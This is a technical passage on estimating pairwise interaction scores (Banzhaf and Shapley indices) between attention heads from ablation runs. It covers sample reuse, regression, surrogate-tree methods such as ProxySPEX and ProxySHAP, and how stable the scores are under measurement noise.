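A researcher can start by plotting the output against the number of intact components. Ten or so sizes, with perhaps fifty random coalitions at each, are enough for a first look and cost little compared with scoring pairs. If f(s) is the average output over all coalitions of size s, then

f(t + 2) − 2f(t + 1) + f(t)

is the second difference averaged over all pairs and all contexts of size t. The bend of the curve therefore shows whether synergy or redundancy dominates at each level of damage. In the four-head network from the earlier sections, f runs 0, 1, 1.67, 2, 9. The average second difference is −0.33 with none or one of the other heads intact and +6.67 with both intact.

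The spread between coalitions of the same size matters too. Where the curve is flat, a small spread means the output is at its floor or ceiling and no pair interacts much, while a wide spread means there may be strong synergies and redundancies that cancel out.

Sensible values of p are those at which the network's performance lies between its ceiling and its floor. Shah and colleagues' second check, the correlation between outputs on individual prompts before and after ablation, helps to rule out values at which the network still scores well on average but gets different prompts right. A logit difference is also a safer measure than accuracy, because accuracy can stay at 100% while the margin shrinks. Researchers should choose p before they look at the pair scores, since picking it afterwards can make a pair with mixed signs look synergistic or redundant.

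For the pairs that matter most, the next step is to compute a profile, which is the average second difference at each context size. The researcher draws several contexts of a given size, runs all four settings of the pair in each, and repeats this for other sizes. Because every context gets a run with both heads ablated, this also avoids the problem in the last column of the first table, where at p = 0.99 only one random run in 10,000 has both heads ablated.

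The shape of the profile gives evidence about the circuit's structure. A pair that interacts regardless of the other components has a flat profile. If the interaction depends on one other component, the profile is a straight line. The line rises if the pair needs that component, and it rises from −1 to 0 if the component is a backup for both. A profile that stays near zero until almost everything is intact suggests a large group of components that are all necessary. A profile that is negative only when almost everything is ablated suggests many interchangeable components.

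For heads A and B in the four-head network, the profile is −2, −2, +5. Every index that weights contexts by size is a weighted average of these values. In a network with 1,024 heads, the Banzhaf score is almost equal to the profile's value at its midpoint, where half of the other heads are ablated, regardless of its values when few heads are ablated.

Finally, the researcher should compute the scores at two or three values of p along the slope. If the output falls from ceiling to floor as the share of ablated heads goes from 2% to 20%, then 0.97, 0.93 and 0.85 would be reasonable choices. In a large network each value needs its own runs, because the numbers of ablated heads barely overlap (51 ± 7 at p = 0.95 and 102 ± 10 at p = 0.9). Pairs whose scores keep the same sign at every value tested can be reported as synergistic or redundant over that range. If a pair's sign changes, the researcher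 should report its scores at all the tested values instead of a single score.

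## Estimating the scores from a limited number of ablation runs

Three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, contain 96 attention heads, which form 4,560 pairs and 2^96 (about 8 × 10^28) coalitions. Butler and colleagues, who ablated heads in this model, needed about 1.7 seconds on one graphics processor to measure the accuracy of a single coalition on 120 questions, so a day allows about 50,000 runs. A researcher therefore has to estimate 4,560 scores from a few thousand runs. Estimators differ in how many pairs' scores each run helps estimate, and in how well they keep output variation from other sources out of a pair's score.

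### Four runs at a time

The most direct way to estimate the Banzhaf score of a pair i and j is to follow its definition. The researcher builds a random context by tossing a fair coin for each of the other 94 heads, runs the model with the pair in each of its four settings, and records the second difference. The average over K contexts estimates the score, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the second differences divided by √K. Using a biased coin instead estimates the weighted Banzhaf index. To estimate the Shapley index, the researcher first draws the context's size, with every size equally likely, and then draws a random context of that size.

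Anything the four runs have in common cancels, so a pair whose joint effect hardly depends on the context needs only a few contexts. However, covering all pairs is slow. With 25 contexts each, the 4,560 pairs take 456,000 runs, or nine days.

Pairs can share some runs. Starting from one random coalition, the researcher switches each head to its opposite state, one at a time, and then switches both heads in each pair together. These 1 + 96 + 4,560 = 4,657 runs yield one second difference for every pair (with its sign reversed if exactly one of the two heads was intact at the start). Repeating this for 25 random coalitions takes about 116,000 runs, or a little over two days. Nearly all of the runs are still used for only one pair, so the method suits a short list of pairs better than a search through all of them.

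### Maximum sample reuse

The signed sum from the exact calculation, with a plus for runs in which i and j are in the same state and a minus for the others, leads to a much cheaper search. It is four times an average over all coalitions, so one can toss a fair coin for every head, run M coalitions drawn this way, and compute

estimate = 4/M × Σ over the M runs of sign(T) × v(T)

Only the signs change from pair to pair, so with 5,000 runs, each of the 4,560 pairs gets an estimate based on all of them. This is called maximum sample reuse. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) introduced it for scoring single training examples, where each run means training a model on a subset of the data. The paper proves that the number of runs needed to keep every score within ε of its true value grows as 1/ε² times the logarithm of n, the number of players. Estimating each player's score separately takes n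 times as many runs. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) developed a sampling estimator for interactions of any size. It works for every index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, and it estimates the variance of each score. Thies and colleagues treat it as the extension of sample reuse to interactions.

Li and Yu show that a simple difference of averages can estimate every weighted Banzhaf value if each player stays in with probability p, so Wang and Jia's claim that it works only for the Banzhaf value is too strict. For a pair, the equivalent is the combination of four group means given earlier (both heads intact, only i intact, only j intact, neither intact).

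This requires the rest of the network to be the same, on average, in all four groups, which independent coin tosses ensure. Under Shapley weighting, the heads' states are correlated, so a difference between group means would mix the effect of i with the effects of the other heads.

Runs can still be reused for the Shapley index if the researcher multiplies each output by the coalition's weight divided by its probability of being drawn, but some of these multipliers are very large. Suppose the researcher draws the number of intact heads uniformly from 0 to 96 and then a random coalition of that size. The coalition in which every head except i and j is intact is drawn about once in 442,000 runs. It carries 1/95 of the pair's Shapley weight, so its output is multiplied by 4,656 before averaging. If it is drawn once among 5,000 runs, it moves the estimate by 93% of the network's output in that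 coalition.

### The sampling error of the reuse estimate

In the Banzhaf estimate, each run contributes +4v(T) or −4v(T). Either way the square is 16v(T)², and the average contribution is the pair's score I. With M independent runs,

variance of the estimate = (16 × mean of v² − I²) / M

where the mean is over all coalitions. The I² term is usually negligible. Thies and colleagues prove a general version, in which the factor for a set of s components is 4^s, so it is 4 for a single head and 64 for a triple.

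As an invented example, suppose the output is accuracy, with a mean of 0.60 over all coalitions and a standard deviation of 0.05. The mean of v² is then 0.3625. With 5,000 runs, the standard error is the square root of 16 × 0.3625/5,000, or 0.034. That is more than half the standard deviation of the output, so the estimate would miss nearly every real joint effect.

Most of this error comes from the constant 0.60, which has nothing to do with interactions. Over all coalitions the plus and minus signs balance exactly, so a constant output contributes nothing to the score. In a random sample of 5,000 runs, one sign typically outnumbers the other by about 70, and the constant then contributes about 4 × 0.60 × 70/5,000 = 0.034. Subtracting the average output from every run before applying the signs removes this contribution. The factor of 16 then multiplies the variance of the output instead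 of its mean square, and the standard error falls to 4 × 0.05/√5,000 = 0.0028, a twelfth of what it was. Combining four group means also cancels the constant, along with the separate effects of i and j. *SVARM-IQ* extends this idea by dividing the runs into more groups.

Even 0.0028 is a large error for most pairs. The squared normalised scores of all pairs add up to the share of variance that pair terms explain. If that share is 30% and all 4,560 pairs contribute equally, each score is about 0.0016 in size. The squared errors would then add up to three times the squared scores, so reporting zero for every pair would be more accurate. If the same 30% comes from only 100 pairs, each of them scores about 0.011, or almost four standard errors. Chance alone would push about one of the other pairs to 3.7 standard errors, so the 100 pairs would only just stand out.

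Reusing runs therefore works well for finding a few strong pairs but poorly for measuring the rest. It still beats switching pairs from a shared starting coalition unless a pair's second differences vary less than about a seventeenth as much as the output.

Reusing runs is less efficient when each run ablates few heads. If each head is left intact with probability p and the score is estimated from group means, the factor of 16 becomes 1/(p²(1 − p)²), provided that the output varies about equally in the four groups. The factor is 123 at p = 0.9, 443 at p = 0.95 and about 10,200 at p = 0.99, because so few runs have both heads ablated. The output will often vary less when fewer heads are missing, which offsets some of the increase. At p = 0.99, its standard deviation would have to be 25 times smaller than at p = 1/2 to give the same standard error.

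For Shapley scores with coalition sizes drawn evenly, the exact formula of Thies and colleagues gives a factor of 215 at 96 heads if the output is constant, and they prove that the factor grows in proportion to n. Drawing coalitions in proportion to one pair's Shapley weights would bring the factor back to 16, but the runs would then suit only that pair. Under equal weighting, the same runs suit every pair, because deciding whether to include each head by a fair coin toss draws coalitions in proportion to all pairs' weights at once.

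### Regression with pair terms

Subtracting a constant is the simplest case of a general method. The index is linear, so for any function g whose scores are known, a pair's score is its score in g plus its score in v − g. The closer g is to the network's output, the less is left to estimate by sampling. After a constant, the next choice for g is the quadratic fit, which has a coefficient for each head and each pair.

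Fitted to a sample of coin-toss runs, it gives estimates of the Banzhaf scores as its pair coefficients, and masks drawn with another p give estimates of the weighted index. (A mask is the list of which heads are intact in a run.) With 96 heads there are 4,657 coefficients to estimate, and the fit needs at least as many runs. Its error variance for a pair is roughly

16 × (variance that the fit leaves unexplained) / (M − 4,657)

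5,000 runs are only 343 more than the number of coefficients, so regression beats reuse only if the quadratic formula explains more than 93% of the output's variance. The threshold falls to about 47% with 10,000 runs and about 23% with 20,000. Regression is a bad choice when runs barely outnumber coefficients, but probably a good one when there are several times as many. Regression for all 1,024 heads of the model would need more than 520,000 runs, or over ten days, just to determine the coefficients.

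When there are fewer runs than coefficients, one can add a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The LASSO, a widely used version, sets most of them to exactly zero. This works well if only a few pairs interact strongly, but it also shrinks the remaining coefficients, and a zero means only that there was too little evidence to include the pair.

### Surrogate trees

A decision tree can model interactions without a list of pairs chosen in advance. It splits the runs by whether one head is intact, choosing the head that best separates high outputs from low ones, and then splits each group again. Every path ends in a leaf, which holds a predicted output. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. Two heads can interact in the fitted model only if they occur on the same path in at least one tree.

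The scores follow from the leaves. To contribute to the score of A and B, a leaf must have both heads on its path. It contributes its predicted output, with a plus sign if the path requires A and B to be in the same state and a minus sign if not, multiplied by a weight that depends on the other heads on the path. The Banzhaf weight is one half for each other head. If the path requires a other heads to be intact and b to be ablated, the Shapley weight is a! b!/(a + b + 1)!. One tree reproduces the four-head network of the earlier sections exactly:

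| Path to the leaf | Output | Sign for A and B | Banzhaf weight | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B ablated | 0 | + | 1 | 1 |
| A ablated, B intact | 2 | − | 1 | 1 |
| A intact, B ablated | 2 | − | 1 | 1 |
| A and B intact, C ablated | 2 | + | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A, B and C intact, D ablated | 2 | + | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| all four intact | 9 | + | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The Banzhaf column sums to 0 − 2 − 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 2.25 = −0.25, and the Shapley column sums to 0 − 2 − 2 + 1 + 0.33 + 3 = +0.33. Both match the scores from the sixteen runs. The calculation is the same for a large collection of trees, but with more terms.

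### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX, the method of Butler and colleagues, builds on SPEX, which searches directly for the few large Fourier coefficients of the output. SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of 100 components. Butler and colleagues noticed that large coefficients tend to belong to nested sets of components. They listed the largest coefficients for each input from a sentiment-analysis task and an image-captioning task. When a set of words or image patches was on the list, more than 80% of the sets made by leaving out one member were on it too. Boosted trees are good at finding this structure because they add one component at a time.

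The method has four steps:

1. Draw masks with a fair coin for each component and run the model on them.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs, choosing the tree settings by cross-validation.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough on both tasks.
4. If it improves the cross-validated error, re-estimate the coefficients that remain by regression on the same runs.

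Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX predicts as well as SPEX with about a tenth of the ablation runs. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for a small sentiment classifier and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time.

The family structure is an assumption about the network. In a simulation with ten five-way interactions and no smaller ones, the trees did poorly because no single component showed any effect. The AND and OR circuits discussed earlier are less prone to this problem, because every subset of their components has a Fourier coefficient of the same size. The evidence for families comes from words and image patches, and nobody has shown that attention heads behave the same way.

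### The attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Butler and colleagues then applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, using the high-school US history part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They studied the 96 heads in each of three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), leaving the rest of the model intact. For each group, they drew 5,000 random coalitions and measured accuracy on the first 120 of the 231 questions, which took about two and a half hours.

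They used the fitted trees to choose a given number of heads to keep, and tested the pruned model on the other 111 questions. They compared this method with a LASSO that had a coefficient for each head and none for pairs, and with the best of 5,000 random sets of the required size. ProxySPEX gave the highest test accuracy in all three layer groups at every pruning level they tried.

This is good evidence that joint effects matter for pruning these heads, but weaker evidence for trees in particular, because the LASSO had no pair terms and so could not represent any interaction. A regression with pair terms would have been a closer competitor. The test set also has only 111 questions, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of up to 4.7 percentage points, although comparing methods on the same questions reduces the effect of this error. The 5,000 masks left 48 ± 5 heads intact, so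 the predictions for much smaller or larger sets are extrapolations.

Butler and colleagues also split the variance of the fitted output into the effects of single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Interactions accounted for a markedly larger share of the variance in the later layers, and most of the increase came from interactions between heads in the same layer. Heads in one layer work in parallel and cannot feed each other, so their joint effects must arise later in the computation, possibly in the layer's own feed-forward part, in later layers, or in the final step that turns a score into a right or wrong answer.

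The ablation method may account for some of the within-layer effects. Butler and colleagues set the output of ablated heads to zero and divided the layer's remaining output by the fraction of heads kept, so if half the heads are missing, the output of the others doubles. Each head's contribution then depends on how many of its neighbours are intact, which produces a joint effect even between heads that otherwise work independently. They used the same rescaling in all three groups, so it doesn't obviously explain why the share grows with depth, but repeating the experiment with mean ablation and no rescaling would show how much of the growth remains.

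The study does not test whether Shapley weights would have selected different pairs. It never ranks pairs by an index, because the pruning step searches for the set of heads with the best predicted output. Shapley scores could be computed from the same trees, but they would be unreliable. In 5,000 masks that keep each of the 96 heads with probability one half, the number of intact heads stays between roughly 30 and 66. About 60% of the Shapley weight falls on context sizes outside that range, where the trees have no training data. To compare weightings, a researcher should also draw some masks at other sizes.

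### ProxySHAP

Thies and colleagues' method, ProxySHAP, uses the same kind of surrogate but computes the scores straight from the leaves, as in the table above. ProxySPEX computes them from the Fourier coefficients, and a tree of depth d can have up to 4^d of these. ProxySHAP's running time for each pair is proportional to the number of nodes in the trees, whatever their depth. In timing tests on nine datasets, it was between twice and more than 10,000 times as fast as the Fourier route, except occasionally for triples in trees of depth three. It can also use all the information in the trees, whereas ProxySPEX discards the smaller coefficients to limit the computation needed for refitting.

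Both methods return the surrogate's scores, so computing them more exactly does not recover an interaction that the trees miss. To correct for this, ProxySHAP can subtract the surrogate's prediction from each measured output, apply sample reuse to the remainders, and add the result to the surrogate's scores. If every coalition is measured, the corrected scores are exact.

The correction brings in sampling error of its own. In the accuracy example, suppose the trees explain 80% of the variance. The remainders then have a standard deviation of 0.022, and the correction adds a standard error of about 0.0013 to every pair. That is less than half the error of reuse alone, but nearly as large as the 0.0016 that a typical pair would score if the joint effects were spread evenly. The correction therefore helps only if the trees' own errors are larger than this. (The figure is a rough guide, since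 ProxySHAP uses the same runs to fit the trees and to correct them, and the remainders are then smaller than they would be on new runs. Thies and colleagues tried splitting the runs between the two jobs, and the estimates got worse.)

Their rule of thumb is to use the correction with fewer than 30 players, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1) for interactions among up to k players. In their tests on 32 tabular datasets, it kept improving pair scores under Shapley weighting with up to 90 players, given enough runs. It made triple scores worse above 30 players, even with many runs. For Banzhaf pairs at 35,000 runs, it stopped helping at about 35 players. A study of 96 heads with 5,000 runs should leave out the correction.

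Thies and colleagues attribute the difference between the indices to the variance of the correction. They compare the leading terms of their bounds and conclude that Banzhaf has the advantage for pairs only above 256 players, but these terms omit the constants. Their exact formulas, evaluated for an output of constant size, give Banzhaf the smaller factor from four players on. At 96 players, the factor is 89 for Banzhaf and 215 for the other index. The correction must therefore help Banzhaf scores less for some other reason, perhaps because the surrogate scores were already closer to the truth.

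The factor of 89 is avoidable. By default, Thies and colleagues sample every coalition size with equal probability, which suits the Shapley index. If a fair coin flip instead decides whether each player is included, the factor for Banzhaf pairs is 16 for any number of players, so the same accuracy takes less than a fifth of the runs. Their Banzhaf results therefore understate how well reuse, and the correction that depends on it, can perform. However, sampling sizes equally lets one set of runs cover both indices.

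### How the estimators compare

Thies and colleagues compared the estimators on 54 datasets of tables, images, texts, molecules and synthetic functions, with 12 to 1,776 players. They measured error as the sum of the squared errors in the scores divided by the sum of the squared true scores, so a method that returned zero for every pair would get 1. They computed the true scores by running every coalition for up to 25 players, and mostly used exact formulas for larger cases.

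| Situation | Lowest error for Banzhaf pairs | Lowest error for Shapley pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Most datasets and numbers of runs | ProxySHAP with trees | ProxySHAP with trees |
| Some datasets | ProxySHAP with a pair-term regression in place of trees | the same, less often |
| About 30 players, many runs | ProxySHAP with trees, mostly | KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression with Shapley-specific weights |

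Thies and colleagues report that ProxySHAP's error was often several orders of magnitude below that of the other methods, which included ProxySPEX and plain sample reuse. For triples, trees performed best in almost every case under both indices.

The players in all 54 datasets are input features, such as table columns, image patches, words or atoms, rather than attention heads. For most tables with more than 25 columns, the model under study was a set of boosted trees, which may favour a surrogate of the same kind. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this but report that ProxySHAP kept its lead on other types of model. To isolate the effect of the extraction step, they also gave ProxySPEX the same default tree settings as their own method, whereas Butler and colleagues tune the settings for each problem. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the faster extraction than for how the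 two methods perform when used as their developers intended.

Thies and colleagues found that shallow trees did best with few runs and deeper trees with many. With many players and few runs, 2,000 trees of depth three beat the default of 100 trees of depth six. A sensible plan for 96 heads is to fit both shallow trees and a penalised regression with pair terms to the same runs, and to trust only the pairs on which the two fits agree.

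### Checking a fit on new masks

Researchers usually test the surrogate by running the network on masks that were not used in the fit and comparing its outputs with the surrogate's predictions. Butler and colleagues used 1,000 new masks per input for their word and image tasks. R² measures the agreement and equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared deviations of the output from its mean. Measurement noise limits how high R² can go, even for a perfect surrogate.

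R² measures the fit of the whole surrogate, and single-head terms may account for most of that fit. If they explain 70% of the variance, a surrogate without interactions reaches an R² of 0.7. It is therefore worth also fitting a surrogate with only single-head terms and reporting how much the interactions raise R².

Scores for particular pairs can also have large errors even when R² is high. With coin-toss masks, 1 − R² is the sum of the squared errors in the normalised scores of sets of every size (plus any error in the average output). For example, if R² is 0.9 and the output has a standard deviation of 0.05, errors spread evenly over the 4,560 pairs would put each score off by 0.0009. If all the error were in one pair, that score would be off by 0.063, which is more than the standard deviation of the output.

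The new masks used to test a fit must also come from the distribution that matches the index. For Banzhaf scores, each component is kept or ablated with equal probability. For Shapley scores, the number of components to keep is drawn uniformly, and then a random set of that size is chosen. A fit that predicts well on the first kind of mask can predict poorly on the second.

Four-run differences in new contexts are a better test for the pairs at the top of the list. Some of the 20 highest of 4,560 estimates will be there partly by chance, so the scores of those 20 pairs will be too high on average. Testing each of the 20 pairs in 25 new contexts takes 2,000 runs, or just under an hour at the speed of the Llama experiment, and gives estimates that don't depend on the surrogate or on how the pairs were selected.

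## How stable the scores are when measurements are noisy

A score can be wrong even after a researcher has run every coalition, because the same coalition can give different outputs on different runs. Sampling error, which comes from running only some of the coalitions, shrinks as the sample grows. The effect of measurement noise also depends on which runs share the noise and how evenly the coalitions are weighted.

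### Where the noise comes from, and when it cancels

A researcher measures v(S) on a sample of a few hundred prompts, and another sample of the same kind of prompt would give a different value. Changing the donor prompt (the one that supplies the replacement outputs) also changes the result under resampled ablation. If the model samples each word of its answer, it may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next with the same coalition.

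Logits measured on fixed prompts under mean ablation are repeatable, apart from rounding, but they depend on which sentences supply the means. Aghilar and colleagues averaged each GPT-2 head over 30 held-out sentences, and a different 30 would shift v a little for most coalitions. Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove the differences between zero, mean and resampled ablation, which can be large enough to matter, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out.

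Some errors cancel in the second difference. If a hard set of prompts lowers all four outputs by c, the second difference changes by −c + c + c − c = 0. An error also cancels if it depends only on whether i is intact, or only on the context. Researchers should therefore use the same prompts, and the same donor for each ablated head, in all four runs of a pair.

Using the same questions in every run can reduce the noise considerably. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and each run uses its own random set of 120. The standard deviation of the measured accuracy is then 0.045, almost as much as the 0.05 by which accuracy varied between coalitions in the invented example of the previous section. The Llama experiment used the same 120 questions in every run, which cancels much of this variation.

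Variation in the joint effect between prompts does not cancel. Two heads may be strongly redundant on one prompt and independent on the next. Because the scores are linear, a pair's score on a set of prompts is the average of its scores on the individual prompts. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the single-prompt scores divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With a standard deviation of 0.4, for example, 200 prompts give a standard error of 0.028. Running more coalitions on the same 200 prompts does not reduce this error. Changing the weighting reduces it only if the new scores vary less from prompt to prompt.

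### Why equal weights minimise independent noise

The case for equal weighting concerns noise that each run has to itself, such as a fresh random donor or a freshly sampled answer. Suppose these errors are independent and all have standard deviation σ. Every context T contributes four runs to a pair's score, each with weight w(T) and a plus or minus sign, and no run belongs to two contexts. The variances of independent errors add up, so

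variance of the score = 4σ² × Σ over all contexts T of w(T)²

There are N = 2^(n−2) contexts, and their weights add up to 1. Expanding the squared distance of the weights from 1/N gives

Σ (w(T) − 1/N)² = Σ w(T)² − 2/N + 1/N = Σ w(T)² − 1/N

The left side cannot be negative, so the sum of squared weights is at least 1/N, and it equals 1/N only if every context has the same weight. The Banzhaf index gives every context the same weight, so it has the smallest possible noise variance, 4σ²/N.

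With twelve heads and all 4,096 coalitions measured once, there are N = 1,024 contexts for each pair, and the noise in a Banzhaf score has a standard deviation of 2σ/32 = 0.0625σ. The standard deviation is 0.27σ for the Shapley index and 2σ for a single context. For the weighted Banzhaf index, the squared weights sum to (p² + (1−p)²)^(n−2), so the standard deviation is 0.74σ at p = 0.9.

The eight runs in which the other ten heads are either all intact or all ablated produce 88% of the noise variance in the pair's Shapley score. Measuring each of these runs ten times and averaging would take 72 extra runs and cut the noise in the score from 0.27σ to 0.13σ, provided that the noise is independent across repetitions.

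### Signal against noise

Lower noise helps only if the score doesn't shrink by a larger factor. The table divides a pair's score by the standard deviation of its noise, for twelve heads with every coalition measured once. The pair belongs to an AND of k heads, which raises the output by 1 when all k are intact. When k = 2, the pair is isolated and its second difference is 1 in every context. All entries after the first row are in units of 1/σ.

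| | Banzhaf | Shapley | Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.9 | Single context, others intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, in units of σ | 0.0625 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 2 |
| Isolated pair | 16 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| AND of 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| AND of 6 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| AND of 7 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| AND of 10 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

For an isolated pair, the Banzhaf index has more than four times the signal-to-noise ratio of the Shapley index. But the Banzhaf score shrinks faster as the conjunction grows, so for conjunctions of seven or more heads the Shapley index has the higher ratio, and weighting with p = 0.9 gives a higher one still. With ten heads, a single second difference in the otherwise intact network, measured with four runs, has eight times the signal-to-noise ratio of a Banzhaf score based on all 4,096 runs.

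The signal-to-noise ratio is highest when each context's weight is proportional to the size of the joint effect there. Equal weights are therefore ideal for a pair that interacts in the same way whatever the other heads do. For a large conjunction, equal weights add noise from many contexts with no joint effect. A researcher can't know the best weights in advance, and choosing them after seeing the data would make noise look like interaction.

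### When only some coalitions are run

With a realistic number of runs, Banzhaf scores are only slightly less noisy than Shapley scores. If every coalition were measured once, the Banzhaf index's advantage would grow exponentially with the number of heads. With 96 heads, the noise in a Shapley score would be about two trillion times the noise in a Banzhaf score, but measuring every coalition would take 2^96 runs, which is infeasible.

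Under any weighting, the absolute weights of all the runs in a pair's score add up to 4, because the context weights add up to 1 and each context has four runs. If a researcher cares about a single pair and divides M runs in proportion to these absolute weights, the noise variance is 16σ²/M for every index. With 4,096 runs and twelve heads, the standard deviation is 0.0625σ for the Shapley index as well. In practice, this is the four-runs-at-a-time method of the previous section.

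Since the noise is now the same for all indices, the index that gives the larger score has the better signal-to-noise ratio. Banzhaf and Shapley tie for conjunctions of two or three heads, and Shapley does better for conjunctions of four or more. For a short list of pairs, measurement noise is therefore no reason to prefer Banzhaf's equal weights.

Banzhaf is again less noisy when the same runs are used to score thousands of pairs. At 96 heads, the sample-reuse factors from the previous section are 16 for Banzhaf and, with coalition sizes drawn evenly, 215 for Shapley. With 5,000 runs, the noise is therefore 0.057σ for Banzhaf and 0.21σ for Shapley, a ratio of 3.7. Shapley again has the higher signal-to-noise ratio for conjunctions of seven or more heads. Shapley compares worse for triples, because the bound of Thies and colleagues grows with the square of the number of players.

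In many studies, independent noise adds little to the sampling error. In the sample-reuse estimate with the average output subtracted, the variance of a Banzhaf score is 16(σ² + V)/M, where V is the variance of the output across coalitions. If σ is a tenth of the output's standard deviation, noise raises the standard error by only 0.5%. But if each of the 5,000 runs in the accuracy example used its own 120 questions, the standard error would rise from 0.0028 to 0.0038. Because noise often adds little, it is usually better to run a new coalition than to repeat an old one.

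### The safety margin

Wang and Jia derive equal weights without assuming anything about the distribution of the noise. Their players are training examples, and v(S), the accuracy of a model trained on S, is noisy because training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. They show that even for a linear regression with one parameter, the distribution of the trained model's error has no tractable formula, and they use this to justify a worst-case analysis.

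Two players i and j are distinguishable by τ if, at every coalition size, adding i raises the output by at least τ more on average than adding j. The safety margin is the size of the smallest change to the value function that can reverse the ranking of such a pair, where size is the square root of the sum of the change's squared values over all coalitions.

Their Theorem 4.4 gives leave-one-out scores a margin of τ, and Shapley values a margin of

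τ × (n − 1) / √(Σ over t from 0 to n−2 of 1/(n−2 choose t))

By Theorem 4.6, the Banzhaf value has a margin of τ × 2^(n/2 − 1), and no other semivalue has a larger one. Semivalues are single-player scores that satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom and never put a negative weight on a contribution. With twelve players, the margin is τ for leave-one-out, 7.3τ for the Shapley value and 32τ for the Banzhaf value.

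In all three cases, the margin is τ divided by the square root of the sum of squared weights that determines the noise in a pair score. Dividing 2 by 1, 7.3 and 32 gives the three standard deviations above, which are 2, 0.27 and 0.0625 in units of σ.

Wang and Jia prove their theorems only for single players, but the argument also applies to the sign of a pair's score. A score is a linear function of the outputs, so the smallest change in the outputs that brings it to zero has a size equal to the score divided by 2√(Σ w(T)²). If the second difference averages at least τ at every context size, reversing the sign of a score in a twelve-head network takes a change of at least 16τ for the Banzhaf index, 3.6τ for the Shapley index and 0.5τ for a single context.

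The guarantee requires an advantage at every coalition size. An isolated pair fits this requirement well, but a pair in a large AND has no joint effect in small coalitions, so the guarantee doesn't cover the cases in which Banzhaf scores shrink most.

The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially with the number of players, but only as fast as the noise does. Independent errors of size σ in all 2^n outputs amount to a total change of about σ × 2^(n/2). The Shapley margin shrinks exponentially relative to this change.

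Wang and Jia mention two further limits. The theorem applies only to exact scores, and they see no fair way to extend it to sampled ones because each semivalue has its own estimators. The Banzhaf value is not the only optimum. Some weightings that treat odd and even coalition sizes differently have the same margin, though it is hard to think of a reason to use them.

### What happened on CIFAR-10 and other datasets

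Wang and Jia trained neural networks on subsets of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and scored the images in five runs that differed only in the random seed of the training. They compared the rankings from different runs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For 20 images, five of them mislabeled, the average correlation was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. When they varied the noise by averaging each subset's accuracy over more or fewer trainings, the Banzhaf ranking stayed the most stable, and its lead widened as the noise grew.

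The weighting probably accounts for only part of the gap. Nobody can compute exact scores for a training set of realistic size, so the paper estimates them, and its estimators differ in how many training runs they use for each value. Sample reuse averages the noise of every run into every Banzhaf value, whereas the usual Shapley estimator bases each example's value on a small fraction of the runs.

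Stability didn't always make the scores more useful. On 13 datasets, Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels and flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest values as mislabelled. Banzhaf found the wrong labels better than Shapley on eight datasets, tied on one, and did worse on four. The results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged examples that were mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that were flagged.

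| Dataset | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Wind | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| CPU | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Shapley beat Banzhaf on Wind by more than Banzhaf beat Shapley on any other dataset. When Wang and Jia used the values to decide how often each example should appear in training, Banzhaf was best or tied for best on 11 of the 13 datasets, usually by about one percentage point or less.

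### Noise that depends on what is missing

Equal weighting is optimal when every coalition is equally noisy. Li and Yu study what happens when the noise has a structure. In their model, called Kronecker noise, each player has a pair of random numbers, one for when the player is present and one for when it is absent, and the noise in v(S) is the product of the numbers that apply. Let α be the variance of the number for an absent player, β the variance for a present player, and γ the covariance of the two. Their Theorem 1 states that if γ is smaller than both α and β, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with

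p = (α − γ) / (α + β − 2γ)

and that it is the only optimum with more than three players. "Most robust" means that the players' scores, taken together, have the lowest entropy (a measure of uncertainty) in the worst case.

The formula is easiest to understand for a single pair. The noise in its weighted Banzhaf score has the variance

(α + β − 2γ)² × [(1 − p)²α + p²β + 2p(1 − p)γ]^(n−2)

Each of the n − 2 other players contributes one factor in square brackets, which is the variance of a weighted average of its "absent" and "present" noise. The best p minimizes this variance. If the two noises are uncorrelated, the best p weights each state in inverse proportion to its variance. With α = β, the best p is 1/2, which agrees with Wang and Jia. With α = 1.5, β = 0.5 and γ = 0, it is 0.75.

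Those last variances come from Li and Yu's simulations, where the noise is extreme. With their ten training examples, the noise variance is 3^10, or about 59,000, times as large for the empty coalition as for the full one. When they fitted a Kronecker model to the noise observed in real training runs, also with ten examples, the optimal values of p were 0.526 and 0.534 on two datasets. These predicted weightings did best among those they compared, but they barely differ from the plain Banzhaf value.

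Resampled ablation probably produces a similarly mild asymmetry. Suppose every ablated head adds independent donor noise with the same variance in each run. When d other heads are ablated, the four runs for a pair include 4d + 4 ablations in total, so the noise variance of the second difference is proportional to d + 1. The least noisy weighting then gives each context a weight proportional to 1/(d + 1). With twelve heads, this weighting ablates an average of 4.5 of the ten others, compared with 5 under the Banzhaf index. This noise does not justify a p of 0.9, which would need a different reason, such as keeping the network close to ordinary use.

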